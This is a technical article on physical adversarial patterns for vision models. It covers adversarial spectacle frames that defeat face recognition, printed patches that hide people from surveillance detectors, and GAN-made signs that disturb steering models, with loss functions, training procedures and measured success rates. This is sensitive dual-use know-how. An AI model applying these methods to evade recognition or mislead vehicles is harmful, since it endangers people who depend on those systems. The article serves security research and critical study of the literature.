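# Adversarial patterns made by generative networks, and whether people could design them by hand

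## How a printed pattern can mislead a vision system

A physical adversarial pattern is a printed image that makes a computer vision model give a wrong output when it appears in the camera's view. It may be a sticker on a table, a pair of spectacle frames or a design on a shirt. Researchers have published such patterns since 2016. In the early ones, a computer adjusted the pixels directly. Many later ones come from generative adversarial networks (GANs), neural networks that learn to produce new images resembling a given collection. People often say that no person could design such a pattern. Testing that claim means separating what the GAN contributes from what the older pixel-by-pixel search could already do, so the older method comes first.

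### What the models output

A classifier takes a whole image and returns a probability for each category in its training data, such as "banana" or "toaster". Its answer is the category with the highest probability, although an operator may also require that probability to pass a threshold. Many face-recognition systems are classifiers with one category for each enrolled person.

An object detector also gives locations. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) targets the detector YOLOv2, which lays a coarse grid over the image and proposes five boxes for each cell. Each box has a position, a width and height, an "objectness" score (the probability that it contains any object) and a score for each class of object. The detector discards boxes with low scores, so a person can vanish from the output if either the objectness score or the score for the class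 "person" falls.

### Adversarial examples and the gradient

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose to make a model get it wrong. In the classic form, the alteration is too slight for a person to notice. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes such alterations as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". The words "intentionally worst-case" are the important ones, because random noise of the same size usually does little harm.

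The gradient is what locates the worst case. Training a network relies on a loss, a number that is high when the output is wrong, and on calculus that shows how each internal weight affects it. The same calculus works on the image. With the weights held fixed, it gives one number for every pixel value, and the sign of that number shows whether brightening or darkening the pixel would raise the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy turned this into a one-step recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

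$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the weights, $J$ the loss and $\epsilon$ the size of the step. The method changes every pixel value by the same small amount, up or down, whichever increases the loss. It is designed for speed, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out, and many small steps give better results than a single large one.

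"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (2014) attributes the effect of such small changes to the way they add up across many inputs. Suppose part of a network computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, and the weights have an average size of $m$. If every input shifts by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$. This total can be large even when $\epsilon$ is tiny, because $n$ is large. A colour image 224 pixels square contains 150,528 values. Random noise raises the sum at some inputs and lowers it at about as many others, so most of its effect cancels out.

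Goodfellow and colleagues also tried the method on one of the simplest models, a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. For this model, the gradient gives the most damaging perturbation exactly. That perturbation raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%, but they report that a person looking at it would not readily connect it with the difference between a 3 and a 7. This is early support for the idea that people could not have drawn such perturbations, but it applies only to very small changes, and a visible printed pattern is not limited to those.

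Computing a gradient requires the model's weights, and an attack that uses them is called a white-box attack. A black-box attack works without access to the target's weights. The attacker may send images to the model and observe its outputs, or rely on transfer, which *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) defines as the ability of adversarial examples made for one model to mislead others with different architectures and training data. To exploit transfer, the attacker computes gradients on their own model and uses the resulting examples against the target. Adversarial examples sometimes transfer poorly. In one of the 2014 tests, they caused errors 89.4% of the time on the kind of network they targeted, and 19.6% of the time on a larger network whose training had included adversarial examples.

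### Why paper is harder than pixels

Someone who alters a digital file can change every pixel, but someone who carries a printed object controls only part of the scene, and distance, angle, light, the printer and the camera all change that part before it reaches the model. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) measured this problem for faces in *Accessorize to a Crime*. Their algorithm defeated the recogniser every time when it could digitally alter the whole face, with an average change of 1.7 units per pixel. Printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 units per pixel, more than thirteen times as much.

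Studies disagree about how often a subtle perturbation survives printing. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed adversarial images on an office printer, with no special preparation, and photographed the pages with a phone. The classifier still got a large fraction wrong. They took the photographs indoors, with the camera pointing roughly straight at the page. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) followed the same experiment with a different phone and found that printing destroyed purely digital perturbations, so the model classified the photographs correctly. The attacks worked again once the optimisation took account of the model's predictions on the photographed prints. Differences in equipment may explain the disagreement. There is less doubt about changes of viewpoint, since earlier studies had found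 that standard adversarial examples often stop working after minor shifts in angle or lighting.

Three remedies became common, and most later work uses some mixture of them.

**Averaging over simulated transformations.** Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, gave this idea its usual name, expectation over transformation. The search no longer looks for an image that works once. It looks for one that works on average across the distortions that it is likely to meet:

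$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log P(y_t \mid t(x'))\right]$$

$T$ is a collection of distortions such as rotation, rescaling, brightness changes and noise, and $t$ is one drawn at random. $P(y_t \mid t(x'))$ is the probability that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class $y_t$ after the image $x'$ is distorted. The full formula also subtracts a penalty for visible difference from the original. At each step the computer samples some distortions, computes the gradient through them and adjusts the image.

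The best-known product of this method is a 3D-printed turtle. In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, a standard classifier labelled it a rifle 82 times, another wrong object 16 times and a turtle twice. The classifier also labelled a printed baseball an espresso, as intended, in 59 of 100 photographs. Athalye and colleagues report that making a pattern work under a wider range of distortions generally requires a larger, and so more visible, change.

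**A penalty for unprintable colours.** Printers cannot reproduce every colour that a screen can show. Sharif and his co-authors printed a palette, photographed it and reduced the colours that came out to a set of 30. Their "non-printability score" rises as a pattern's pixels move away from those colours. Thys and his co-authors used a simpler version, in which each pixel $p$ pays its distance to the nearest colour in the printable set $C$:

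$$L_{nps} = \sum_{p} \min_{c \in C} |p - c|$$

**A penalty for abrupt pixel changes.** Cameras are bad at capturing extreme differences between neighbouring pixels, so a pattern that depends on them will probably fail. The usual penalty is total variation, which adds up the differences between each pixel and the ones below and beside it:

$$L_{tv} = \sum_{\text{pixels}} \sqrt{d_{\text{below}}^2 + d_{\text{beside}}^2}$$

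Here $d_{\text{below}}$ and $d_{\text{beside}}$ are the differences in value between a pixel and those two neighbours.

Smoothness has a side benefit. Natural images mostly change colour gradually, so a smooth pattern also tends to look a little less like static.

### Spectacle frames and a toaster sticker

Sharif's group put the ingredients together for face recognition. Their method is pixel optimisation: start with some pattern, compute the gradient, adjust the pixels and repeat. The pattern filled a pair of thick spectacle frames that covered about 6.5% of the face image. It began as a solid colour, and for up to 300 rounds the computer placed the frames on photographs of the wearer, shifted and tilted them slightly, and recoloured them to reduce

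$$\sum_{x \in X} \mathrm{loss}(x + r, c_t) + \kappa_1 TV(r) + \kappa_2 NPS(r)$$

where $r$ is the pattern, $X$ the set of photographs, $c_t$ the person to impersonate, and $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ set the weight of the smoothness and printability penalties. A run took a laptop up to about four and a half hours, and a printed frame cost about 22 cents.

Three of the researchers wore the printed frames in front of two recognition networks, trying both to impersonate a chosen target and to "dodge", where any wrong name counts as success. In five of the six dodging tests, the networks misidentified at least 97% of the photographs. In the sixth, frames of the standard size failed completely, and larger ones succeeded in 80% of photographs. Impersonation was less consistent, succeeding in at least 87% of photographs for four of the six pairings of wearer and target, but in about 16% for the other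 two. The photographs were taken under conditions that favored the attack, in a room without exterior windows, at a fixed distance and with a neutral expression.

A pattern can sometimes cause an error without being optimised, which is relevant to designing one by hand. When Sharif and colleagues tested a commercial recognition service as a black box, they first digitally added spectacles in random colours, and for several images this immediately produced a wrong identification. To cause a particular misidentification, they had to search for a pattern, which in that trial took between 25 and 134 queries on average, depending on the pair of faces.

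The spectacles suited one wearer. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, wanted a universal pattern, one that works in any scene, and they dropped the requirement that it be subtle. A patch, in their sense, completely replaces a small region of the image. They searched for the patch $p$ that gives the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,\,l,\,x}\left[\log P(y^* \mid A_{t,l}(p, x))\right]$$

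The operator $A_{t,l}$ applies the distortion $t$ to the patch and pastes it at location $l$ in image $x$, and $y^*$ is the class the attacker wants. The formula again uses expectation over transformation, but now also averages over backgrounds and positions. Because the patch must work against any background, the attacker does not need to know the scene in advance.

In the demonstration, a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed patch beside the banana, it chose "toaster" with 99% confidence. The researchers also tested digitally whether a patch optimised on four networks would fool a fifth. It did, but it had to be fairly large to work reliably. In a physical test on an unrelated phone app, the patch had some effect only when it filled a significant part of the picture. The researchers suggest this may be because they had not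 included a printability penalty.

Brown and colleagues used an ordinary picture of a toaster, pasted in the same way, as their control. This is the first thing a person would think of trying, and it did far worse than the optimised patch. They suggest that classifiers learn to respond to the most salient item because they must give one label to an image that may contain several things, and that optimisation can produce an input more salient to the network than any real toaster. They did not test this explanation separately. The comparison is good evidence that copying the target object is a weak strategy, but it does not show whether a person who understood the network better could do more.

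### Hiding a person, and how to score a detector

An attack on a detector can be measured by its effect on recall and precision. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its predicted boxes that are correct. A predicted box normally counts as correct if the area it shares with a true box is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover.

Suppose a test set contains four people, and a detector returns five boxes that are, in order of confidence, right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The detector found three of the four people, so its recall is 75%, and three of its five boxes are right, so its precision is 60%. Both figures depend on where the operator sets the confidence threshold, so researchers also compute average precision, which Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018), in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*, define as the area under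 the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies. A simple estimate is the mean of the precision each time the detector finds another person (1, 1 and 0.75 here), counting zero for the person it missed, which gives 2.75/4, or about 0.69.

Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the average precision values for all classes. If the same detector scores 0.89 on cars, its mAP is 0.79. If everyone then wears an adversarial pattern and the detector finds only one of the four people, with its most confident box, average precision for people falls to 0.25 and mAP to 0.57. A lower score under attack means a stronger attack. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) cites patches that lowered a YOLO detector's score from 65.70% to 0.02%.

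Thys and his co-authors used recall for their headline result. Earlier attacks on detectors had concentrated on stop signs, which all share a shape and a colour. People differ in clothing, build and pose, and offer no fixed place for a patch. The researchers therefore began with a collection of pedestrian photographs and let the detector itself draw boxes around the people. They pasted a patch at the centre of each box, with random changes of size, angle (up to 20 degrees either way), brightness and contrast, plus some noise. The detector ran again, and the computer adjusted the patch, which had started as random pixels, to reduce

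$$L = \alpha L_{nps} + \beta L_{tv} + L_{obj}$$

The first two terms are the printability and smoothness penalties, with weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ chosen by trial. The last term is the highest objectness score left in the image. The team also tried lowering the "person" score, and the product of the objectness and "person" scores.

| Patch on each person | Recall |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
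| Optimised to lower the "person" score | 77.58% |
| Optimised to lower both scores together | 39.31% |
| Optimised to lower objectness | 26.46% |

The first row is 100% because the detector's own boxes served as the truth. In the second row, covering part of a body lowers the score by about 13 points. The best optimised patch lowers it by about 74, so most of its effect comes from the arrangement of its pixels. The choice of objective matters almost as much as whether the patch is optimised at all, since one optimised patch did only modestly better than noise.

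These figures come from patches added to photographs digitally. For the printed version, a card about 40 centimetres square, Thys and colleagues provide video footage and their judgement that it works "quite well" if the person holds it in the right position. They also say that the patch transfers poorly to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a very different architecture. One of their patches, made by lowering both scores together, looked like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. An optimised pattern can evidently contain something a person would recognise, even when nobody intended it to.

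### The GAN game

None of these three patterns involved a GAN. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced GANs as a way to produce realistic images, not as an attack. "Adversarial" refers to a contest between two networks. The generator $G$ turns a latent vector $z$, a list of random numbers, into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the collection of real images. The paper compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police, with each side improving because the other does.

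Training adjusts the discriminator to make this quantity as large as possible:

$$\max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{data}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term rewards high probabilities for real images $x$. The second rewards low probabilities for generated ones. The generator has no influence on the first term, and training adjusts it to push the second the other way:

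$$\min_G \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

This objective rewards the generator for images that the discriminator rates as probably real. Its gradient is weak early in training, because the first images are so poor that the discriminator rates them as almost certainly fake. In practice the generator therefore maximises $\log D(G(z))$, which favours the same outcome with a much stronger gradient. If the discriminator gives a generated image a 1% chance of being real, $\log D(G(z))$ is about a hundred times as steep as the original objective.

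Training alternates between rounds of updates to each network. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that, under generous assumptions, the generated images end up with the same distribution as the real ones, and the discriminator can do no better than output one half every time. In real training, a generator that gets too far ahead of the discriminator may map many different latent vectors to the same image, which reduces the variety of its output.

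A GAN trained only on photographs of spectacles produces pictures of spectacles, and nothing in that training makes them adversarial. The adversarial effect has to come from the gradients or outputs of the model under attack, such as a face recogniser or a person detector, just as it does in pixel optimisation. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2019) uses this information during training, to produce generators called adversarial generative nets. Other methods use it after training, to search a finished generator's latent vectors for an image that causes an error.

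## Training a generator to produce adversarial patterns

In pixel optimisation, the attacker needs a formula for every property the pattern should have. Smoothness and printability have formulas, but nobody has one for spectacle frames that look like something an optician would sell. After their 2016 work on spectacles, Sharif and colleagues tried several hand-made rules for ordinary-looking frames, with little success. Their adversarial generative nets, described in a 2017 preprint and a 2019 journal article, use a large set of examples instead. A GAN learns from these what real frames look like, and further training pushes its generator towards frames that also mislead a face recogniser.

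### Learning what spectacles look like

The researchers ran 430 image searches for spectacles, varying the colour, style and brand, and collected 26,520 pictures. Some showed cups, vases or company logos, and others showed glasses on a model's face, so the team trained a small classifier to keep only frames on a white background. That left 8,340 images. Frames also differ in shape, which makes them hard to align with a face automatically, so a texture-synthesis program copied the colours and texture of each pair onto one fixed silhouette. The program's output varies from run to run, so the team ran it twice per image to get 16,680 training images.

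The team also limited the training images to printable colours. They printed a chart of every colour a screen can show, photographed it, and changed each colour in the images to the nearest one the printer could reproduce. A generator that imitates those images should then mostly produce printable colours. The 2016 method had instead penalised unprintable colours during the search.

The generator takes a latent vector of 25 numbers, each between −1 and 1, and returns a colour image of 64 by 176 pixels. The image contains 33,792 values, so the 25 numbers describe a design very compactly. The researchers tried several sizes and kept those that gave the best-looking and most varied frames. They first trained the generator and discriminator for 200 passes through the images, without the face recogniser.

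### Adding the face recogniser

The attack begins when a third network joins the training. This is the face recogniser $F$, and its weights stay frozen, because the finished frames have to work on the recogniser as it stands. For impersonating person $t$, Sharif and colleagues define the attack term as

$$\mathrm{Loss}_F = F_t(x + G(z)) - \sum_{i \neq t} F_i(x + G(z))$$

Here $x$ is a photograph of the attacker, $x + G(z)$ is the same photograph with the generated frames pasted on, and $F_i$ is the probability that the recogniser assigns to person $i$. The probabilities add up to 1, so the expression equals $2F_t - 1$, where $t$ is the target. It rises from −1 to 1 as $F_t$ rises from 0 to 1. For dodging, the signs swap, and the expression becomes $1 - 2F_c$, where $c$ is the attacker's true identity. Training increases this quantity, although it is called a loss.

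One update of the generator goes as follows:

1. The generator turns a batch of random latent vectors into pictures of frames.
2. The discriminator scores the pictures. Calculus then gives $d_1$, the direction in which the pictures would have to change to score as more realistic.
3. The computer pastes the frames onto photographs of the attacker and runs the recogniser. The same calculus gives $d_2$, the direction that would raise $\mathrm{Loss}_F$ fastest.
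4. The computer shrinks the longer of the two gradients to the length of the shorter one and takes a weighted average, $d = \kappa\, d_1 + (1 - \kappa)\, d_2$.
5. It adjusts the generator's weights so that the pictures move in direction $d$.

These updates alternate with updates to the discriminator, which continues to learn from real and generated frames. Training stops when the recogniser makes the desired error, or after one pass through the data.

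The shrinking in step 4 gives $\kappa$ a stable meaning. Without it, if the attack gradient were a hundred times as long as the realism gradient, the weighted average would follow the attack almost entirely, whatever weight the researchers chose.

The article is inconsistent about what $\kappa$ does. Equation 3, the generator's objective, multiplies the attack term by $\kappa$, so a larger value would mean a stronger attack. Algorithm 1 instead multiplies the realism gradient by $\kappa$, as in step 4 above, and the accompanying explanation matches the algorithm. On that reading, the researchers' chosen value of 0.25 gives realism a quarter of the weight and the attack three quarters. Longer runs produced frames that stood out, so the researchers limited training to a single pass. The attack therefore tends to pull the generator away from ordinary spectacles even when a discriminator is used.

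### Level on a screen, ahead on paper

Sharif and colleagues tested the method on four face recognisers. Two used a large architecture called VGG, and two used a compact one called OpenFace. For each architecture, one recogniser was trained to identify 10 people and the other 143. Three of the four correctly identified the people in at least 98% of ordinary test photographs, and the 143-person OpenFace recogniser did so in 86%. All four had also been trained on faces wearing ordinary generated frames, so that simply wearing glasses would not cause a misidentification.

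In the digital tests, the computer pasted frames onto photographs of people the networks were trained to recognise, using all ten people for each small network and 20 picked at random for each large one. A dodge counted only if the correct person's probability fell below 1%, and an impersonation only if the target's probability exceeded 92%. For the printed tests, described below, the score is the share of video frames that the recogniser misclassified as intended.

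| Average over the four networks | Adversarial generative net | Pixel optimisation (2016 method) |
|---|---|---|
| Digital dodging | 100% | 100% |
| Digital impersonation | 94.5% | 96.5% |
| Printed dodging | 97% | 67% |
| Printed impersonation | about 70% | 31% |

In the digital tests, where the researchers set no requirements for printing or appearance, adjusting the pixels directly worked as well as using the GAN. But a version of this direct method that kept every colour close to its starting value succeeded in at most 13% of impersonations on any network.

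The team tested the printed patterns in a room with a ceiling light and no exterior windows. Three of the article's authors served as attackers, and each tried both dodging and impersonation against all four networks. The team photographed each attacker 45 times from a fixed distance. The attacker kept a neutral expression while moving their head up and down, left and right, and in a circle. They wore 3D-printed eyeglass frames marked with green dots, which the team used to calculate how the pattern would sit at each angle. The team then drew 48 designs from each finished generator, printed the one that did best digitally, and attached it to the frames. Finally, they filmed the attacker making the same movements and classified about 75 video frames per attempt.

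Most of the gap in dodging comes from one of the three wearers. For him, the 2016 method failed completely on three networks and misled the fourth in 36% of frames, while the new method averaged about 95%. For the other two wearers, the old method averaged about 95% and the new one 99%. The gap in impersonation remains when he is left out, with the old method averaging 46% and the new one 67%.

The article gives the average success rate for printed impersonation as 68% in one place and 70% in another. The twelve individual results range from 3% to 100% and average 67.6%. Many of the matches were too weak for a cautious operator to accept. When a match had to clear the network's confidence threshold, the average fell to about 37%, and four of the twelve attempts never succeeded.

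The way targets were chosen inflates these numbers. When an impersonation failed, usually because the generator had produced near-black or near-white pixels that did not survive printing, the team picked another target at random and tried again. They went through 22 targets to get 12 results. The old method was tested only on the remaining targets, which the new method had already managed to imitate.

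Further tests varied the brightness from a dim corridor's to a well-lit shop's while wearers kept their heads still. Dodging succeeded in 96% of frames and impersonation in 61%. For these tests, the team had measured how the printed colours shift with the light and included these shifts in training. When they left this step out for one wearer, his dodging rate fell from 88% to 40%.

In an experiment with handwritten digits, the researchers generated whole images instead of pasting patterns onto photographs. They trained ten generators, one for each digit, to draw digits that a classifier would misread. The classifier misread only 8.34% of the 600,000 drawings. An automatic filter then kept the tenth of the misread drawings most likely to be legible to people, which left 5,004.

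It is hard to tell how much of the improvement in the printed spectacles is due to the GAN, because the new method also used training images in printable colours and allowed a choice of 48 designs per attempt. The researchers did not test the same method without the discriminator. The next design to appear was tested this way, but only in digital images.

### AdvGAN and the contribution of the discriminator

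An adversarial generative net invents an object from random numbers. AdvGAN, which Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, introduced, starts from an image that already exists. Its generator takes the image $x$ and returns a perturbation $G(x)$, and the attacker submits the sum $x + G(x)$. Training reduces

$$L = L_{adv} + \alpha L_{GAN} + \beta L_{hinge}$$

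The first term of the training objective is the target model's loss for the class the attacker wants. The second comes from a discriminator that compares $x + G(x)$ with unaltered images. The third is zero until the perturbation exceeds a chosen size, then grows with the perturbation. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the relative weights of the three terms.

Xiao and colleagues attacked a digit classifier with and without the discriminator, under the same limit on how far any pixel could change. The full method, AdvGAN, caused the intended error 98.3% of the time. The rate was 91.1% without the discriminator's term, and 86.2% with a simpler objective that only penalised the size of the perturbation. The improvement is a little surprising, because the discriminator's term is meant to control how the images look. The researchers suggest that AdvGAN's images may succeed because they are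 closer to real ones, but they did not test this separately. The seven-point gain is among the clearest measurements of what a discriminator adds to an attack, but it comes from small grey digits that were never printed, and the attack already worked nine times in ten without the discriminator.

The larger change is that the attacker needs the target model's gradients only while training the generator. Pixel optimisation computes new gradients for every image, whereas AdvGAN's trained generator produces a perturbation for any new image in one pass. Xiao's team call this "semi-whitebox". They report that AdvGAN takes less than a hundredth of a second for 1,000 images, against more than three hours for an optimisation-based attack, although AdvGAN's figure excludes the time spent training the generator.

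The researchers also attacked models whose weights they could not see, by training a substitute to copy the target's outputs and then training the generator against the substitute. When the substitute was trained only on ordinary images, the attack succeeded between 31% and 87% of the time on three classifiers of digits, and no more than about 13% of the time on two classifiers of small colour photographs. The researchers then alternated between training the substitute and training the generator, each round sending the current adversarial images to the target and adding its outputs to the substitute's training data. Success rose to at least 90% on the digits and around 80% on the photographs.

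Models trained on adversarial examples were much harder to fool. AdvGAN fooled them between 5.6% and 29.5% of the time, usually more often than the older attacks in the comparison. It also took first place in a public contest to attack a hardened digit classifier, which still classified 92.76% of the digits correctly under AdvGAN's attack.

A typical early generator could target only one wrong class, so an attacker who wanted a different class had to train again. A later generator, described in *AI-GAN* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), removed this limit by taking the desired class as an input alongside the image. On a set of photographs with 100 classes, it produced the chosen error 87.76% of the time on average.

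The other limit is that the attack term for the spectacles needs a fixed list of people, whereas many face-recognition systems measure how alike two photographs are, which lets them handle people who were not in the training data. In *AdvFaces*, Deb, Zhang and Jain (2019) trained a generator to lower that similarity score, or to raise it for a chosen target. The generator alters a digital photograph rather than producing something to wear. Across five recognition systems, the altered photographs avoided a match between 61% and nearly 100% of the time, but impersonation succeeded only 20% to 24% of the time. A standard pixel-optimisation attack reached 77% impersonation on one of the systems. The generator's clearest advantage was that its photographs looked more like the originals. On a scale where 1 means identical to the original, they averaged 0.95 in the tests of avoiding a match, compared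 with 0.29 for the pixel attack.

### PhysGAN and steering

A car approaching a roadside sign sees it from dozens of distances and angles, and the model that steers the car outputs an angle, with no list of classes to choose from. Kong, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *PhysGAN*, trained a generator to produce one printed sign that would disturb the steering throughout the approach. Its objective again combines realism and attack, $L_{GAN} + \lambda L_{ADV}$, with the attack term

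$$L_{ADV} = \beta \exp\left(-\frac{1}{\beta}\, l\big(f(X_{orig}), f(X_{adv})\big)\right)$$

$X_{orig}$ is a video clip showing the original sign, $X_{adv}$ is the same clip with the generated sign in its place, $f$ is the steering model, and $l$ measures the difference between the steering angles that $f$ predicts for the two clips. The term shrinks towards zero as that difference grows, so reducing the term increases the steering error. In every frame, the computer stretches the generated sign to fit the outline of the real one, so training includes the changes of viewpoint expected for the printed sign. The discriminator compares the new sign with the original advertisement.

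For the printed test, Kong and colleagues filmed drives towards a roadside board and used the footage to train both a steering model and the generator. They pasted the generated sign over the board, drove past it again at 20 miles per hour, and ran the steering model on the recording. With one advertisement, the largest error was 19.17 degrees, in the last frame before the car passed. The original version of that sign never caused an error above 1.5 degrees. The frame-by-frame results confirm that 19.17 degrees is the maximum, although the paper's introduction calls it an average. The average was about 4.8 degrees for that sign and about 7.2 degrees for the other. Most of the error came near the end of the drive, when the sign filled more of the picture.

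The PhysGAN paper compares its method with RP2, which optimises a perturbation for road signs directly. On the printed signs, the root-mean-square steering error for one steering model was about 4.8 degrees with RP2 and 8.6 with PhysGAN, and the other two models showed similar gaps. But RP2 worked from a single scene, while PhysGAN trained on video clips. The extra viewpoints could account for much of the difference, and an optimiser could use them too, as expectation over transformation does.

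In a final trial on the road, a human driver followed the computed steering errors at 5 miles per hour, with each video frame standing for one second of driving. The car reached the kerb after 10 seconds with PhysGAN's sign, but with RP2's it drifted by up to 1.09 metres and did not reach the kerb. No car steered itself in any of these experiments. The steering model had also been trained on drives past the same sign that the attack replaced, so the results are weak evidence about other roads.

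### PS-GAN and patches that suit their surroundings

PhysGAN's sign had to resemble one particular advertisement. A patch leaves the attacker free to choose what it looks like, and Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual-Sensitive GAN for Generating Adversarial Patches*, used this freedom to pick something that people expect to see. Traffic signs in many old cities carry scrawls and stickers. Their method, PS-GAN, therefore starts from a "seed patch", such as a rough drawing from a public collection of 50 million, and turns it into an adversarial version of the same drawing. Training solves

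$$\min_G \max_D \; L_{GAN} + \lambda L_{patch} + \gamma L_{adv}$$

$L_{GAN}$ comes from a discriminator that compares the patched sign with the clean sign, so it measures the realism of the whole scene. $L_{patch}$ is the distance between the finished patch and its seed, and penalising it keeps the drawing recognisable. $L_{adv}$ falls as the classifier assigns less probability to the correct label. The constants $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ weight the last two terms.

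PS-GAN also determines where the patch goes. A separate network, already trained on ordinary photographs, maps how much each region of the image contributes to that network's classification, and PS-GAN places the patch where the contribution is highest. The patch covers only about 1.5% of the image.

Liu and colleagues show that the attack strengthens as the patch is altered further from its seed drawing. The classifier named 85.6% of the traffic signs correctly with the original drawing, 12.5% with the least altered of the patches they display, and 1.5% with the most altered. People made the seed drawings, so the comparison also offers some evidence about hand design. An ordinary doodle did far less damage than its optimised version, and Brown and colleagues found a similar gap between an ordinary picture of a toaster and their optimised patch. But nobody drew the doodles to mislead a classifier,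 so they are a weak test of what a person could do on purpose.

Later researchers doubted that PS-GAN's patches blend in. *Generating Adversarial yet Inconspicuous Patches with a Single Image* (2020) reports a survey with 102 responses, in which people noticed a patch in 89.90% of the images that carried one from PS-GAN. They noticed the patches of Brown and colleagues, which are not disguised, in 93.63% of images, and reported a patch in 12.15% of untouched images. The paper also proposes another method, whose patches people noticed in 36.96% of images. Its generators build the patch in stages, from coarse to fine, and each stage has its own discriminator. *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022) describes this as repeating PS-GAN's process at several scales, with the aim of making a patch that resembles a transparent layer over the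 background.

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) trains a conditional GAN, whose generator receives some description of the desired image along with, or instead of, random numbers. It criticises earlier GAN methods for giving the generator too little information, often just noise or a class label. According to the paper, patches from those earlier methods look more natural than patches made by optimising pixels, but they adapt poorly to complex scenes and the attacker has little control over what they depict.

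## Searching the images a pretrained generator can make

The generators described so far are trained to attack a particular model, so a new target usually requires more training. Another approach uses a published GAN that has already been trained on a large collection of ordinary images. The attacker keeps the generator's weights fixed and searches for a latent vector whose image misleads the target. This search doesn't use the discriminator, which is needed only during training.

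Hu, Kung and colleagues, in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (2021), used this approach to hide people from object detectors. Most of their patches are pictures of dogs made by BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. BigGAN takes a category and a latent vector of 120 numbers, so the team fixed the category at "dog" and searched only the 120 numbers. Pixel optimisation could instead adjust each of the 49,152 values in the 128-pixel-square picture separately.

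### One round of the search

The search begins with 120 random numbers from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve centred on zero that also supplied the latent vectors for the generator's training. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The generator turns the latent vector $z$ into a patch, $P = G(z)$.
2. The detector locates the people in a batch of eight photographs, and the computer pastes the patch onto their clothing.
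3. The detector runs again on the patched photographs. For each box, the computer multiplies the objectness score by the "person" probability, and it keeps the highest product in each photograph.
4. The computer finds the gradient of that product for the patch's pixels, as in pixel optimisation, and then carries it back through the generator to find how each of the 120 numbers affects the product.
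5. The computer adjusts the 120 numbers slightly to lower the product. If any number has passed a limit $\tau$, the computer moves it back to the limit.

The search reduces the total loss

$$L_{total} = L_{det} + 0.1\, L_{tv}, \qquad L_{det} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \left[ D^j_{obj}(I'_i)\, D^j_{cls}(I'_i) \right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of photographs in the batch and $I'_i$ is a patched photograph. $D^j_{obj}$ is the objectness score for box $j$, $D^j_{cls}$ is its "person" probability, and $L_{tv}$ is the total variation penalty. The loss doesn't measure whether the patch looks like a dog, which depends on the generator and on the limit.

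The fourth step is the main difference from pixel optimisation. Changing one latent number may alter the dog's fur, its pose and the background together, and the gradient adds up the effect of all these pixel changes on the detector. The search therefore cannot change one pixel on its own.

The fifth step applies this rule to each number $z_i$ in the latent vector:

$$z_i \leftarrow \min(\max(z_i, -\tau), \tau)$$

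If $\tau$ is 2, for example, the numbers 0.5, −3.1 and 2.4 become 0.5, −2 and 2. A tight limit makes the images more natural because it keeps the vector close to those used to train the generator. About 99.7% of values from a standard normal distribution lie between −3 and 3, and a vector far outside that range may produce an image unlike any photograph.

A tight limit also weakens the attack. A looser limit permits all the same vectors and more, so tightening it can only remove patches from the search. Hu and colleagues also argue that a detector trained on large datasets learns to ignore most natural distortions, so the more natural a patch looks, the closer it is to something the detector already ignores. They compared five patches with different maximum latent values, and the patches that people ranked as less natural were the stronger attacks.

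Their usual limit was 50, which is extremely loose for numbers that started mostly between −3 and 3. *DAP* (2023), which proposes a rival method, repeated the GAN search against the detector YOLOv3 with three limits. The mAP under attack was 52.81% with a limit of 1, 47.57% with 50 and 49.67% with 100. Loosening the limit from 1 to 50 therefore strengthened the attack, lowering mAP by about five points. The attack was slightly weaker at 100, even though that limit permits every patch that 50 does, which shows that the search does not always find the best patch available.

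### What the natural appearance costs

Hu and colleagues tested their patches on 288 photographs from INRIA, a standard collection of pictures of people. They again treated the detector's own boxes as correct, so the mAP without a patch was 100%. They compared their patches with one that Thys and colleagues had made by pixel optimisation, without trying to make it look natural.

The pixel-optimised patch was stronger on all six detectors. It reduced mAP to 2.13% on YOLOv2, against 12.06% for the GAN patch, and to 3.25% on YOLOv4-tiny, against 8.67%. The gap was smaller on Faster R-CNN, at 39.41% and 42.47%. The test conditions favoured the GAN patches, because each had been optimised against the detector it was tested on, whereas the pixel-optimised patch had been trained only on YOLOv2. When the team tested the GAN patch for YOLOv4-tiny on YOLOv2, mAP rose to 34.68%.

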